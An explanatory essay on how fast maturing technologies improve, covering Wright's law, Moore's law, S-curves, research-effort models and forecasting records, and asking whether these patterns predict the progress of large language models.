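# Rates of improvement in maturing technologies, the investment in AI, and whether past patterns apply to it

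## What the claim says and how improvement is measured

Most technologies work badly at first. Maturation is the period that follows, often lasting decades, in which engineers refine the technology, factories produce it in volume and the public adopts it. During maturation, some technologies halve in cost every couple of years, others improve by a few per cent a year, and some stall. Artificial intelligence (AI), here mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is early in its maturation and has attracted an unusual amount of investment. The record of earlier technologies is one of the few guides to how AI will develop, and people disagree about how reliable that guide is.

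In everyday talk, the optimistic view is that today's AI is the worst people will ever use. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, gave an early version in *What people ask me most. Also, some answers* (2023). He wrote that the AI of the day was "the worst AI you are ever going to use" because at least one more major round of advances was coming. But he also said he had no idea how good AI would get, and he expected technical, economic or regulatory limits to slow it at some point. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, went further in a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024). He called GPT-4, then his company's leading model, "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use again". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he added that the next two generations would each be a lot smarter and that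 "we are not near the top of this curve".

### Three versions of the claim

Mollick and Altman make different claims in similar words. Statements like theirs can mean that AI will not get worse, that it will keep improving at about its present rate, or that it will improve faster than it does now. People who repeat the slogan tend to switch between these meanings, which require different evidence.

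The claim that AI will not get worse is close to true by definition if it is about the technology. The frontier is the best performance any existing system has reached at a given date, and it can fall only if the best system disappears and nobody can rebuild it. An AI model is a computer file, which its owner can copy. The relevant evidence is therefore about whether knowledge survives, and the claim would hold even for a technology that had not improved in fifty years.

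Critics of the slogan are mostly talking about the product. Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025), points to web search, where results got worse even as servers and algorithms improved, because marketers learned to fill the web with pages built to catch searchers. Rufus Rock, in *Are LLMs the Best That They Will Ever Be?*, expects the pressure to make money from chatbots to bring advertising and less relevant answers even if the underlying models improve. Some users already complain of decline. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a thread of about a thousand comments, nearly all hostile, on a new model at the chatbot service Character.ai. Such threads attract unhappy users, so they are poor evidence about the average user. The objection is still fair if the slogan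 is a promise to customers, but a worse product doesn't lower the frontier of what AI can do.

Continued improvement at the present rate is a much larger claim. Supporting it requires a measure that means the same thing at the start and end of a long series, and a reason to think that whatever drove the trend will persist. Other technologies matter most here, because they show how often a steady rate has lasted and what ended it. The word "steady" is also ambiguous. Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence*, an article on Mollick's later book, reports that he thinks linear or exponential growth is more likely than a standstill. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so its percentage rate keeps falling. A quantity that goes 10, 20, 30, 40 grows by 100%, then 50%, then 33%.

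The claim that improvement is speeding up requires evidence that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A high rate is not evidence of this. A mechanism would also support the claim, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses the main candidate, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

### Frontier, price and adoption

People arguing about progress also confuse the frontier, which is the best performance available, with the price of a fixed level of performance and with adoption. The price is the cost of getting a stated result, such as an hour of light at a given brightness or answers to a given set of questions at a given accuracy. The frontier and the price can change independently. A company may advance the frontier by spending ten times as much on each answer, without changing the price of last year's performance. Engineers may also make last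 year's performance ten times cheaper while the best system stays the same.

AI-RDN's *Why AI feels worse even as it gets better* complains of repeated prompts to move to a $249 plan for Google's Gemini. It argues that chatbots may not be getting less capable, but that people unwilling to pay a lot have less access to that capability. Someone with a fixed budget can therefore find that the AI they use gets worse in a year when the frontier advances.

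Adoption is the number of people or firms that use a technology. It usually levels off because almost everyone who would use the technology already does, whether or not the technology is still improving. Once every household has a refrigerator, adoption stops rising, but refrigerators may still get cheaper and use less power. Likewise, if the number of AI users levelled off, that would be weak evidence that AI models had stopped improving, and if it rose, the cause could be people finding uses for existing models. The subject here is the frontier and the price. Adoption matters here only as a cause of improvement, because sales pay for research and producers gain experience as they make more.

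### Rates and doubling times

A rate of improvement is the yearly percentage or multiple by which a stated measure gets better. When the percentage stays the same, the growth is exponential, and small differences in the rate lead to very large differences in the measure over time.

If a product costs $100 and gets 10% cheaper each year, it costs $90 after one year, $81 after two, $53 after six and $48 after seven, so its price halves in a little under seven years. For fast-growing quantities, it is easier to state the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* months is multiplied by 2 to the power 12/*d* each year. Doubling every four months means three doublings a year, or eightfold growth. Doubling every seven months means about 3.3-fold growth a year, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives as "over three times" a year.

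| Steady growth | Multiple after one year | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year (doubles in 7.3 years) | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Doubles every two years | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Doubles every seven months | 3.3 | 380 |
| Doubles every four months | 8 | about 33,000 |

The two-year row shows the pace in the usual form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Improvement can also be measured against production instead of time, as in Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units produced so far.

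Exponential growth looks slow and then sudden, although the quantity doubles at a constant rate. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the last step adds 8, as much as all the growth before it, counting from zero. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, the series is a straight line. If the growth rate itself rises, the line bends upward. In an extreme case, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the first takes 12 months, the next 6, and the next 3. Those intervals add up to 24 months, so the quantity would become infinite in two years. Mathematicians call growth that reaches infinity in finite time hyperbolic. In practice, as *From AGI to ASI* notes, limits typically bring growth rates down long before that point.

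### The S-curve

Growth that meets a limit often follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens towards a ceiling. The commonest formula for it, the logistic curve, needs only one line:

growth per year = *k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

Here *y* is the present level, *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the growth rate at the start. While *y* is tiny compared with *L*, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As *y* approaches *L*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and so does growth. Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow at the inflection point, which on a logistic curve is at half the ceiling.

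Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles yearly. After five years it reaches 32 with no ceiling, 31.9 with a ceiling of 10,000, and 31.0 with a ceiling of 1,000. A measurement error of 5% would hide these differences. After ten years it reaches 1,024 with no ceiling, 929 with the higher ceiling, and 506 with the lower one, so the effect of the lower ceiling is obvious.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), explain why better statistics cannot make the early forecast reliable. Early data contain a lot of information about the starting growth rate but very little about the later slowdown. Some S-curves stay purely exponential up to half their ceiling before slowing. For these curves, even unlimited perfect measurements from the exponential stretch would not reveal the ceiling.

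Real data are noisier, which makes the ceiling harder to estimate even when the forecaster knows the right formula. In a small simulation in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025), John D. Cook drew points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added a little random error and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software found no answer with points only from the early part of the curve, and it still failed with points up to the inflection point. When the data extended well past that point, the estimates ranged from about 0.83 to 1.70, and they narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18 when the data extended further.

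Forecasters who fit S-curves too early tend to place the bend close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues cite the long run of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, and a July 2020 paper that forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. The true count had passed ten times that figure by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to AI data that others had read as exponential and found an inflection point already in the past, though they accept that the data alone cannot rule out either shape. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) puts their fit at the top of a list of forecasts that predicted a flattening too soon. Alexander agrees that every exponential trend ends, but he argues that this doesn't show when, and that predicting the date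 requires studying the process behind the curve: the physical limits, the cost of continuing and who is willing to pay.

### How an AI model is made, run and scored

For AI, that process begins with training. A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. To build a language model, engineers feed the network a passage of text and have it calculate a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. A program compares the result with the word that actually came next, then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a vast body of text. In post-training, developers then adjust the same numbers further, using, for instance, examples of good answers, people's choices between rival answers, or problems whose solutions a computer can check.

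Running the finished model, with its numbers fixed, is called inference. The formula takes the user's text and produces the next piece of a word, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Developers can also have a model write out intermediate steps at length before it answers, which takes more calculation per question and often gives better results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and this extra calculation, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more training data.

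Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference uses, or the capacity to do it. Ten thousand chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second carry out about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days of continuous use. More compute generally makes for a better model. *From AGI to ASI* distinguishes two ways that capability might depend on effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods. In the first, capability rises in proportion to effective compute, so if one grows exponentially, so does the other. In the second, each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute, so exponential growth in it produces only linear progress. Counting chips can't show which is right, so someone has to measure what the models can do.

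Developers and outside testers usually measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Benchmarks work well for comparing two models from the same year but less well for measuring progress over many years. Ge and colleagues point out that because a score cannot exceed 100%, it cannot show whether growth is exponential. This limit can also produce an S-curve when the underlying improvement is steady. For example, if a model starts with 2 right answers in 100 and its odds of answering correctly triple every year, its yearly scores are 2, 6, 16, 36, 62, 83, 94 and 98. The scores level off because they are approaching the test's maximum, even though the odds keep improving at the same rate.

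By then the benchmark is what researchers call saturated, and they write a harder one. Scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, so they give no basis for a long-term trend line, as *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) notes. There are two main ways around this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on each task and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon, and it has no upper limit. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using models that have taken several of the tests to link the tests.

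The results of both methods depend on which tasks are chosen. Test-makers favour tidy, self-contained problems that a computer can mark, and most work is messier. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* notes that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most purposes. It also says that AI may improve at different rates on different kinds of work, much as wind turbines have fallen in price more slowly than solar panels.

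## Theories of why technologies improve and why they slow

Production of two technologies can grow at similar rates while their prices fall at very different rates. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared price and production records for 51 products. Total production to date grew by about 37% a year for solar panels and 43% for wind turbines, but panel prices fell about 11% a year and turbine prices about 4%. A useful theory has to explain that difference, and also why a single technology improves quickly in one decade and slowly in another. Economists and engineers have attributed the pace of improvement to production, research, the way a product's parts fit together, and physical limits. Several of these causes produce the same curve, so a curve that fits the data well seldom shows which cause is responsible.

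### Wright's law and Moore's law

The oldest theory starts from production. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft, observed that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the working hours needed to build one more fell by 20%, as Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, recount. The general form is Wright's law, or the experience curve:

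*c* = *c*₀ × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *c* is the cost of one unit, *x* is cumulative production (every unit made so far), *c*₀ is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. The formula doesn't include time, so cost falls only as more units are made. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, 2^(−*b*) is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. The 200th unit then costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64% as much as the 100th.

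Moore's law, generalised, depends on nothing except the date, since cost changes by the same percentage every year. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws coincide when cumulative production grows steadily. Suppose it grows at a continuously compounded rate *g*, so that *x* = *x*₀ × e^(*gt*) after *t* years. Putting this into Wright's law gives

*c* = *c*₀ × *x*₀^(−*b*) × e^(−*bgt*)

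Everything before the last term is constant, so cost falls exponentially at the rate *b* × *g*.

If each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, the yearly fall in cost depends on how fast cumulative production grows. At 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years and cost falls about 8% a year. At 5% a year, it doubles every 14 years and cost falls only about 1.6% a year. A maturing technology can therefore improve more slowly each year even though its experience curve hasn't changed, and a plot of price against date can make it look as if the technology is nearing its limit.

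This slowdown happens gradually. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (Pueyo, 2019) gives a formula for cumulative production that can be used to calculate the delay. If growth in annual output suddenly drops from 30% to 5%, cumulative production is still growing about 10% a year a decade later, and cost is still falling about 3% a year. If annual output stops growing, each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as long as the one before. An industry that has made ten years' worth of its current output needs ten more years to double that total and cut cost by another 20%, then twenty years for the next 20%, then forty.

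Sahal's result also makes the two laws hard to tell apart. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every industry they examined. Lafond and colleagues add that cumulative production can look steady even when annual output is erratic, because summing over many years smooths the fluctuations. Only an industry whose output surges or collapses for reasons unrelated to its costs allows a clean comparison of the laws. In other industries, falling prices may be causing production to grow, because they raise sales.

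### Practice, scale, size and new combinations

The usual explanation of Wright's law is learning by doing, in which workers get faster and engineers remove wasted steps. Pueyo notes that in Wright's own figures, the cost of materials fell much less with experience than the cost of labour did, which makes sense if the savings came from people getting better at their jobs.

But firms that produce more also tend to spend more on research. As Ouassou and colleagues explain, anyone using a formula with production as its only variable will attribute to production savings that came from research. Adding research spending as a second variable solves the problem in principle, though the data are rarely good enough to separate the two effects. After studying a large chemicals producer, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen proposed in 2000 that production experience lowers costs mainly by leading firms to do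 more research, because it raises their expectations of future sales and so makes research worth paying for.

Economies of scale are a separate mechanism that depends on how much a factory makes this year, regardless of its past output. A mould that costs $1 million adds $100 to the cost of each part if it makes 10,000 parts, and $1 if it makes a million. According to Nagy and colleagues, Goddard argued in the 1980s that scale alone drives cost reductions. His theory awkwardly implies that costs should rise again when annual output falls, which Wright's does not.

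Changing a product's size can also improve its performance or lower its cost. Doubling the length, width and height of a furnace multiplies its wall area by four and its volume by eight, so each tonne of contents needs half as much wall. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, cite a 1974 finding by Bela Gold that doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its cost by about 40%. Transistors improve by shrinking, since halving their length and width lets four fit in the space of one. Basnet and Magee argue that such scaling rules partly explain why technologies improve at different rates, because the same engineering progress brings a larger gain in some products than in others.

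One model explains exponential improvement by recombination, in which inventors make new ideas by joining old ones, often from distant fields. The Wright brothers, for example, compared flying to riding a bicycle, which the rider must constantly balance. They learned from birds to steer with the wing tips, and from a twisted cardboard box how to warp a wing. If the number of new ideas each year is proportional to the number already available, the stock of ideas grows exponentially. Inventors eventually use up the worthwhile combinations, however, unless science occasionally supplies entirely new effects. Because ideas can come from other industries, a product can improve even while its own sales are flat.

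### How a product's design affects its rate of improvement

None of these mechanisms says much about why *b* should be 0.32 in one industry and 0.07 in another. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derive it from the product's design. Their model treats a product as a set of parts, each with its own cost, and treats innovation as blind trial and error. Each attempt has four steps:

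1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the parts that a change to it would affect. There are *d* of these, counting the part itself.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if they add up to less than the old ones, and otherwise discard them.

The simplest case is a single part whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of all attempts to lower its cost succeed when the cost is 0.5, but only one in ten succeeds when it is 0.1. A success halves the cost on average, so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the last. Cost ends up inversely proportional to the number of attempts, which is Wright's law with *b* equal to 1 and attempts in place of units produced.

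Dependence between parts makes success rarer, because several new costs have to come out low at once. If three parts depend on one another, halving their cost makes the next success about eight times less likely. In the long run the exponent is

*b* = 1 / (*γ* × *d*)

where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve any single part. With *γ* equal to 1, cost falls 50% per doubling of attempts when parts are independent, about 20% when each change affects three parts, and about 7% when it affects ten. The total number of parts drops out of the formula, although having more of them lengthens the slow period at the start. A machine with a thousand parts in small separate groups should eventually improve as fast as one with ten.

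In real products, some parts are more entangled than others. The part that improves most slowly makes up a growing share of the cost and eventually determines how fast the whole product's cost falls. McNerney and colleagues simulated this in designs with seven parts. When four parts were equally slow, their gains averaged out and the total cost fell smoothly. When one part was much slower than the rest, the cost stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The model gives a reason why some technologies improve in jumps, and why long flat periods don't always mean that progress has ended.

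Basnet and Magee use the same idea to compare whole fields, drawing on work by the engineer Daniel Whitney. Engineers can divide a computer chip into blocks that hardly affect one another. They have much less freedom with machines that carry power, where they must match the parts that pass energy along, give single parts several jobs to save weight, and get rid of waste heat. This would help explain why computing has improved faster than engines, and *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017) tests the link empirically.

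The model's main weakness is that it assumes engineers search blindly. In practice they learn from earlier attempts, and they can redesign a product so that its parts interfere less, which should speed up improvement. Another weakness is that no one can observe an "attempt" directly. If attempts rise in step with production, the model yields Wright's law, and if they grow by a constant percentage each year, it yields Moore's law. The model therefore supports both laws but doesn't establish whether production or time drives progress.

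### Research effort

Growth economists usually ignore the product's design and count researchers instead. Their standard equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, is

yearly growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

*A* is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a given area of chip. *S* is research effort, and *θ* is a constant that fixes the scale. The exponent *λ* describes how much faster progress gets when more people work at the same time. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* describes how much harder progress gets as the technology advances. If it is zero, progress gets no harder.

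For *A* to improve at a constant rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so growth in *S*^*λ* must exactly cancel growth in *A*^*β*. A quantity that grows at rate *g* grows at rate *p* × *g* when raised to the power *p*. Writing *g*_*S* for the growth rate of effort and *g*_*A* for that of technology, this means *λ* × *g*_*S* = *β* × *g*_*A*, or

*g*_*A* = *λ* × *g*_*S* / *β*

Steady improvement requires steadily growing effort whenever *β* is above zero. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 2, research effort growing at 4% a year sustains improvement of 2% a year. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) follows earlier work in calling the ratio *λ*/*β* the returns to research effort.

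Estimates of *β* differ widely between fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) puts it at 0.2 for chip density and 3.4 for the productivity of the whole US economy, taking *λ* as 1. At 0.2, each doubling of density raises the number of researchers needed to keep the same pace by about 15%, while at 3.4, each doubling of productivity raises it more than tenfold. Chips are therefore unusually easy to keep improving, even though doubling their density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times over that period, and 21 increases of 15% come to roughly 18-fold.

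The equation implies that improvement slows but does not stop if effort stays constant. If a technology is improving at 10% a year when its research staff stops growing, then ten years later it is improving at 8.3% a year if *β* is 0.2, 5% if *β* is 1, and 2.3% if *β* is 3.4.

A single large increase in effort speeds up improvement only temporarily. Doubling the staff doubles the rate of improvement at first (if *λ* is 1), but the technology then reaches the harder problems sooner, and the rate falls back towards the one that growth in effort can support. The technology stays at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached, twice as high if *β* is also 1. A surge of investment can therefore produce several years of rapid progress that end when spending levels off, even if spending stays high.

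Two older theories are special cases of the equation. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, *β* is 0 and *λ* is 1, so a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth indefinitely, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. When both exponents are 0, the technology improves exponentially at a constant rate regardless of effort, which is a generalised form of Moore's law. If *A* adds to *S*, as in recursive self-improvement, growth could speed up without any more people.

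Both sides of the equation are hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that the equation makes sense only if *A* is on a scale where exponentially growing effort eventually produces exponential growth in *A*, and for many measures it is unclear whether *A* should be the number itself or its logarithm. Effort is also hard to define. Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but they could not build a series that counted all the relevant research because the price depended on work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

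### Limits and successive S-curves

In Wright's formula cost keeps falling towards zero, and in the research-effort equation *A* can rise without limit. Physics often rules out both. A motor that turns 90% of its electricity into motion can improve on that measure by at most a ninth. Pueyo argues from thermodynamics that every economic activity uses some energy, so its physical cost has a minimum above zero, and he adds this minimum to Wright's law as a constant. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $20 is this minimum and the rest falls 20% with each doubling of production. The first doubling cuts the price by 16%, and the eleventh by 6%.

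The same slowdown can occur far from any physical limit. Ouassou and colleagues use the same formula for a product in which some parts get cheaper and others don't. The parts that don't get cheaper come to make up most of the price. An analysis of hydrogen equipment by Böhm and colleagues shows a similar shift. In one kind of cell, metal plates that got 18% cheaper with each doubling of production fell from 51% of the cost to 24% after production had risen a thousandfold. Parts with less room to improve then made up more of the cost, so the price of the whole cell fell more slowly.

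Writing for managers in 1986, Richard Foster proposed a general theory centred on technological limits. He plotted performance against research effort instead of time and described an S-curve. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) summarises his reasoning. Early research brings little visible progress because people are still learning and running into dead ends. Once they know what works, each dollar buys a large improvement. Later the gains shrink as the technology nears the limits set by physics or its basic design. On this theory, spending more on research brings a technology to its limit sooner but does not raise that limit.

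Gans and colleagues doubt that technology alone determines the shape of the curve. They compare two electric car companies that started with the same lithium-ion batteries. Better Place built stations where drivers could swap batteries, which suited the batteries of the day, and went into liquidation in 2013 after investors put in more than $1 billion. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and kept developing the battery, whose cost fell 90% between 2010 and 2018. The comparison shows that a firm can settle too early on a design that then stops improving. It is weaker evidence against physical limits, since neither company was close to one.

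Many apparent limits on a technology's performance have been limits of a particular firm or design. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reviews two cases. Clayton Christensen found that the flattening in his data on individual components was specific to certain firms. Rebecca Henderson studied the optical equipment that prints circuits on chips and found that its performance had levelled off only temporarily.

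When one design does run out, another may replace it. A series of S-curves can then add up to a long exponential, which is how *The real cost of sequencing* (2016) describes Moore's law and similar trends. The total is

*T* = sum of *K*ᵢ / (1 + e^(−*r*ᵢ(*t* − *τ*ᵢ)))

with one logistic curve for each design *i*, where *K* is the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *τ* the date of the inflection point. If a new design arrives every nine years and each has ten times the ceiling of the last, performance grows by an average of 29% a year. On a logarithmic chart it climbs a staircase around a straight line. The ceilings have to multiply for this to work. If each design added the same amount as the one before, the long-run trend would be linear.

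In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) looked for such steps in the densest chips sold by Fairchild and Intel between 1959 and 2013. They identified six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. They linked several of the waves to new methods, such as a new type of transistor commercialised in 1964 and printing with deep ultraviolet light in the 1990s. Six curves have many adjustable parameters, but they still scored better than an exponential trend with one change of slope on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

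Singh and colleagues instead see long records as random fluctuations around a constant rate, and regard S-curves as short stretches that disappear when the record gets longer. The two views lead to different forecasts after, for example, three flat years. If progress comes in waves, those years suggest that a method is exhausted and that further growth depends on a replacement. If the fluctuations are random, the flat years are little help in predicting the next one. Even the wave theory gives no reason to expect that a replacement will be ready in time or bring another tenfold gain.

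### Where the theories disagree

The theories' predictions differ when production and research stop growing together. Suppose annual output has been growing 30% a year and cost falling 8% a year, and then either output or research effort levels off while the other keeps growing.

| Theory | Annual output levels off | Research effort levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, generalised | Cost still falls 8% a year | Cost still falls 8% a year |
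| Wright's law | The fall slows, to about 2% a year after a decade | Cost still falls 8% a year |
| Economies of scale alone | Cost stops falling | Cost still falls 8% a year |
| Research-effort equation | Cost still falls 8% a year | The fall slows if *β* is above zero |
| Foster's S-curve | The ceiling stays where it is | The technology takes longer to reach the same ceiling |

The design-complexity model differs from the other theories because its main prediction is about the product's design. If engineers separate parts that used to interfere with one another, costs should start falling faster even when output and research spending follow their old trends. Recombination theory is also distinctive in predicting that a discovery in an unrelated field can speed up a technology's improvement even when its own industry has changed nothing.

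In most mature industries, sales growth and research growth slow together, often while the technology approaches a physical limit. Wright's law, the research-effort equation and the S-curve then all predict a slowdown, so researchers can't tell from price data alone which one explains it.

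## Statistical records of many technologies

A forecaster who doesn't know why a technology's price is falling can still ask how long such falls usually last. Researchers have tried to answer this by collecting records for dozens of technologies and checking how well the early part of each record predicts the later part.

Price trends can differ enormously even within one industry. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare three sources of electricity. In 2013 dollars, the price of a watt of solar panel capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 ($256 at the time) to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330. Electricity from new US nuclear plants became two to three times as expensive. The inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear power and solar panels both entered practical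 use in the late 1950s, so age doesn't explain why only solar panels got cheaper.

### Forecasting from past costs alone

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. They kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement and treated each as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

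Here *y* is the natural logarithm of cost, *μ* is the average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with a typical size (standard deviation) of *K*. In this model, a random walk, a price rise caused by a shock is permanent and later falls start from the higher price, whereas an ordinary trend line implies that a price above the line will return to it.

The forecast simply starts from the latest cost and continues the average change over the past *m* years. If the model is right, the variance of the error in log cost after *τ* years is

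*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term in the bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated average rate, which carries into every year of the forecast. This second term is the larger one when the forecast covers more years than the past record.

Suppose a cost has been falling about 10% a year (*μ* = −0.10), *K* is 0.15 and the record contains 20 yearly changes. The central forecast for ten years ahead is e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20), or 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58. The range within one standard deviation of the forecast is e^(−1.58) to e^(−0.42), or 21% to 66% of today's cost, and the true cost should fall in that range about two times in three.

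Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, or making forecasts from a past date with only the data available then. They took six consecutive yearly costs, forecast the cost in each of the next 20 years where the record allowed, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

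Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to shocks that tend to persist, so that one bad year often follows another. They added a parameter for this persistence, with the same value for every technology. In the worked example, the correction widens the range to between 17% and 80% of today's cost. The chance that the product will cost more in ten years than it does today rises from about 4% to 10%. They chose the parameter's value, 0.63, to match the errors they had observed. Averaging estimates from the individual technologies gives about 0.25, which still predicts errors that are too small, so the correction matches the size of past errors without fully explaining them.

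Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts became more accurate with more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they tested in their main analysis. This suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable, because old data would make forecasts less accurate if rates changed often. But more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall somewhat less than forecast. Few records are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead, so this is only weak evidence that improvement slows as technologies age.

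The number of forecasts also overstates the independent evidence, because long records produce far more forecasts than short ones. Based on the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, US milk alone accounts for a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts, and milk, aluminium, magnesium, transistors, memory chips and solar panels together account for more than half. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern.

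Their solar panel forecast can now be checked against later data. Their central forecast, made from the 2013 price, works out at about $0.30 a watt for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the typical 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, slightly below the forecast even before adjusting for inflation. They also find that panel costs have fallen about 12% a year since 1990. However, Farmer co-wrote both papers, and one success for a technology already known for getting cheaper is weak evidence about the others.

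Expert forecasts have often done worse, erring in both directions. Farmer and Lafond cite decades of US nuclear forecasts that were too low by a factor of about three. Baumgärtner and Farmer note that the large models used in climate research previously overestimated the future cost of renewable energy substantially. Projections from past trends did better, though few people paid attention at the time.

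The costs of fast-improving technologies are harder to forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's data, *K* is typically about 0.10 when cost falls exponentially at a rate of 0.10 a year, and about 0.40 when the rate is 0.50. With 20 years of data, a ten-year forecast for the faster technology has a standard deviation of nearly a factor of five in either direction. A forecaster could be confident that its cost would fall a long way and still be very unsure of the eventual price.

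### Time or production as the predictor

Farmer and Lafond's method uses only the date. If production drives improvement, as in Wright's law, forecasts that take production into account should be more accurate.

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies, using earlier data to predict later costs that were already known. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind, especially over short horizons. Goddard's formula, which uses only current annual output, did worse over short horizons. A formula that combined Wright's law with a time trend fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. Because production and time usually move together, the combined formula could be fitted to past fluctuations without becoming any better at predicting future costs.

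Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The costs of beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to predict.

Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law an advantage by using the actual future production of each of their 51 products, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Wright's law still beat Moore's law only slightly, because cumulative production had grown steadily. A government deciding whether to subsidise a technology therefore can't learn much from these records about what would happen if production departed from its trend.

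Some researchers think that time is the better guide. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied 28 technological domains, each a group of products that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Performance followed an exponential trend over time (Moore's law) in all 28, including domains where patenting had not grown exponentially. When they replaced time with the number of patents, as a measure of effort, the relationship fitted well in fewer than half of the domains. They conclude that Moore's law better describes long-term progress across many designs, while experience curves may suit a single design in one factory. But patents are a rough measure of effort, and fitting past data is easier than forecasting.

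Baumgärtner and Farmer still regard the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law as open, and they expect renewable energy to test them more clearly. At present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. If costs keep falling at the same yearly rate, as Moore's law predicts, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible paths for production. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, so even this test may take decades.

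### How widely the rates differ

The median technology among the 53 that Farmer and Lafond studied became about 7% cheaper each year. Only five became more than 25% cheaper each year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Moore's law for chips is therefore a poor guide to how quickly technologies usually improve.

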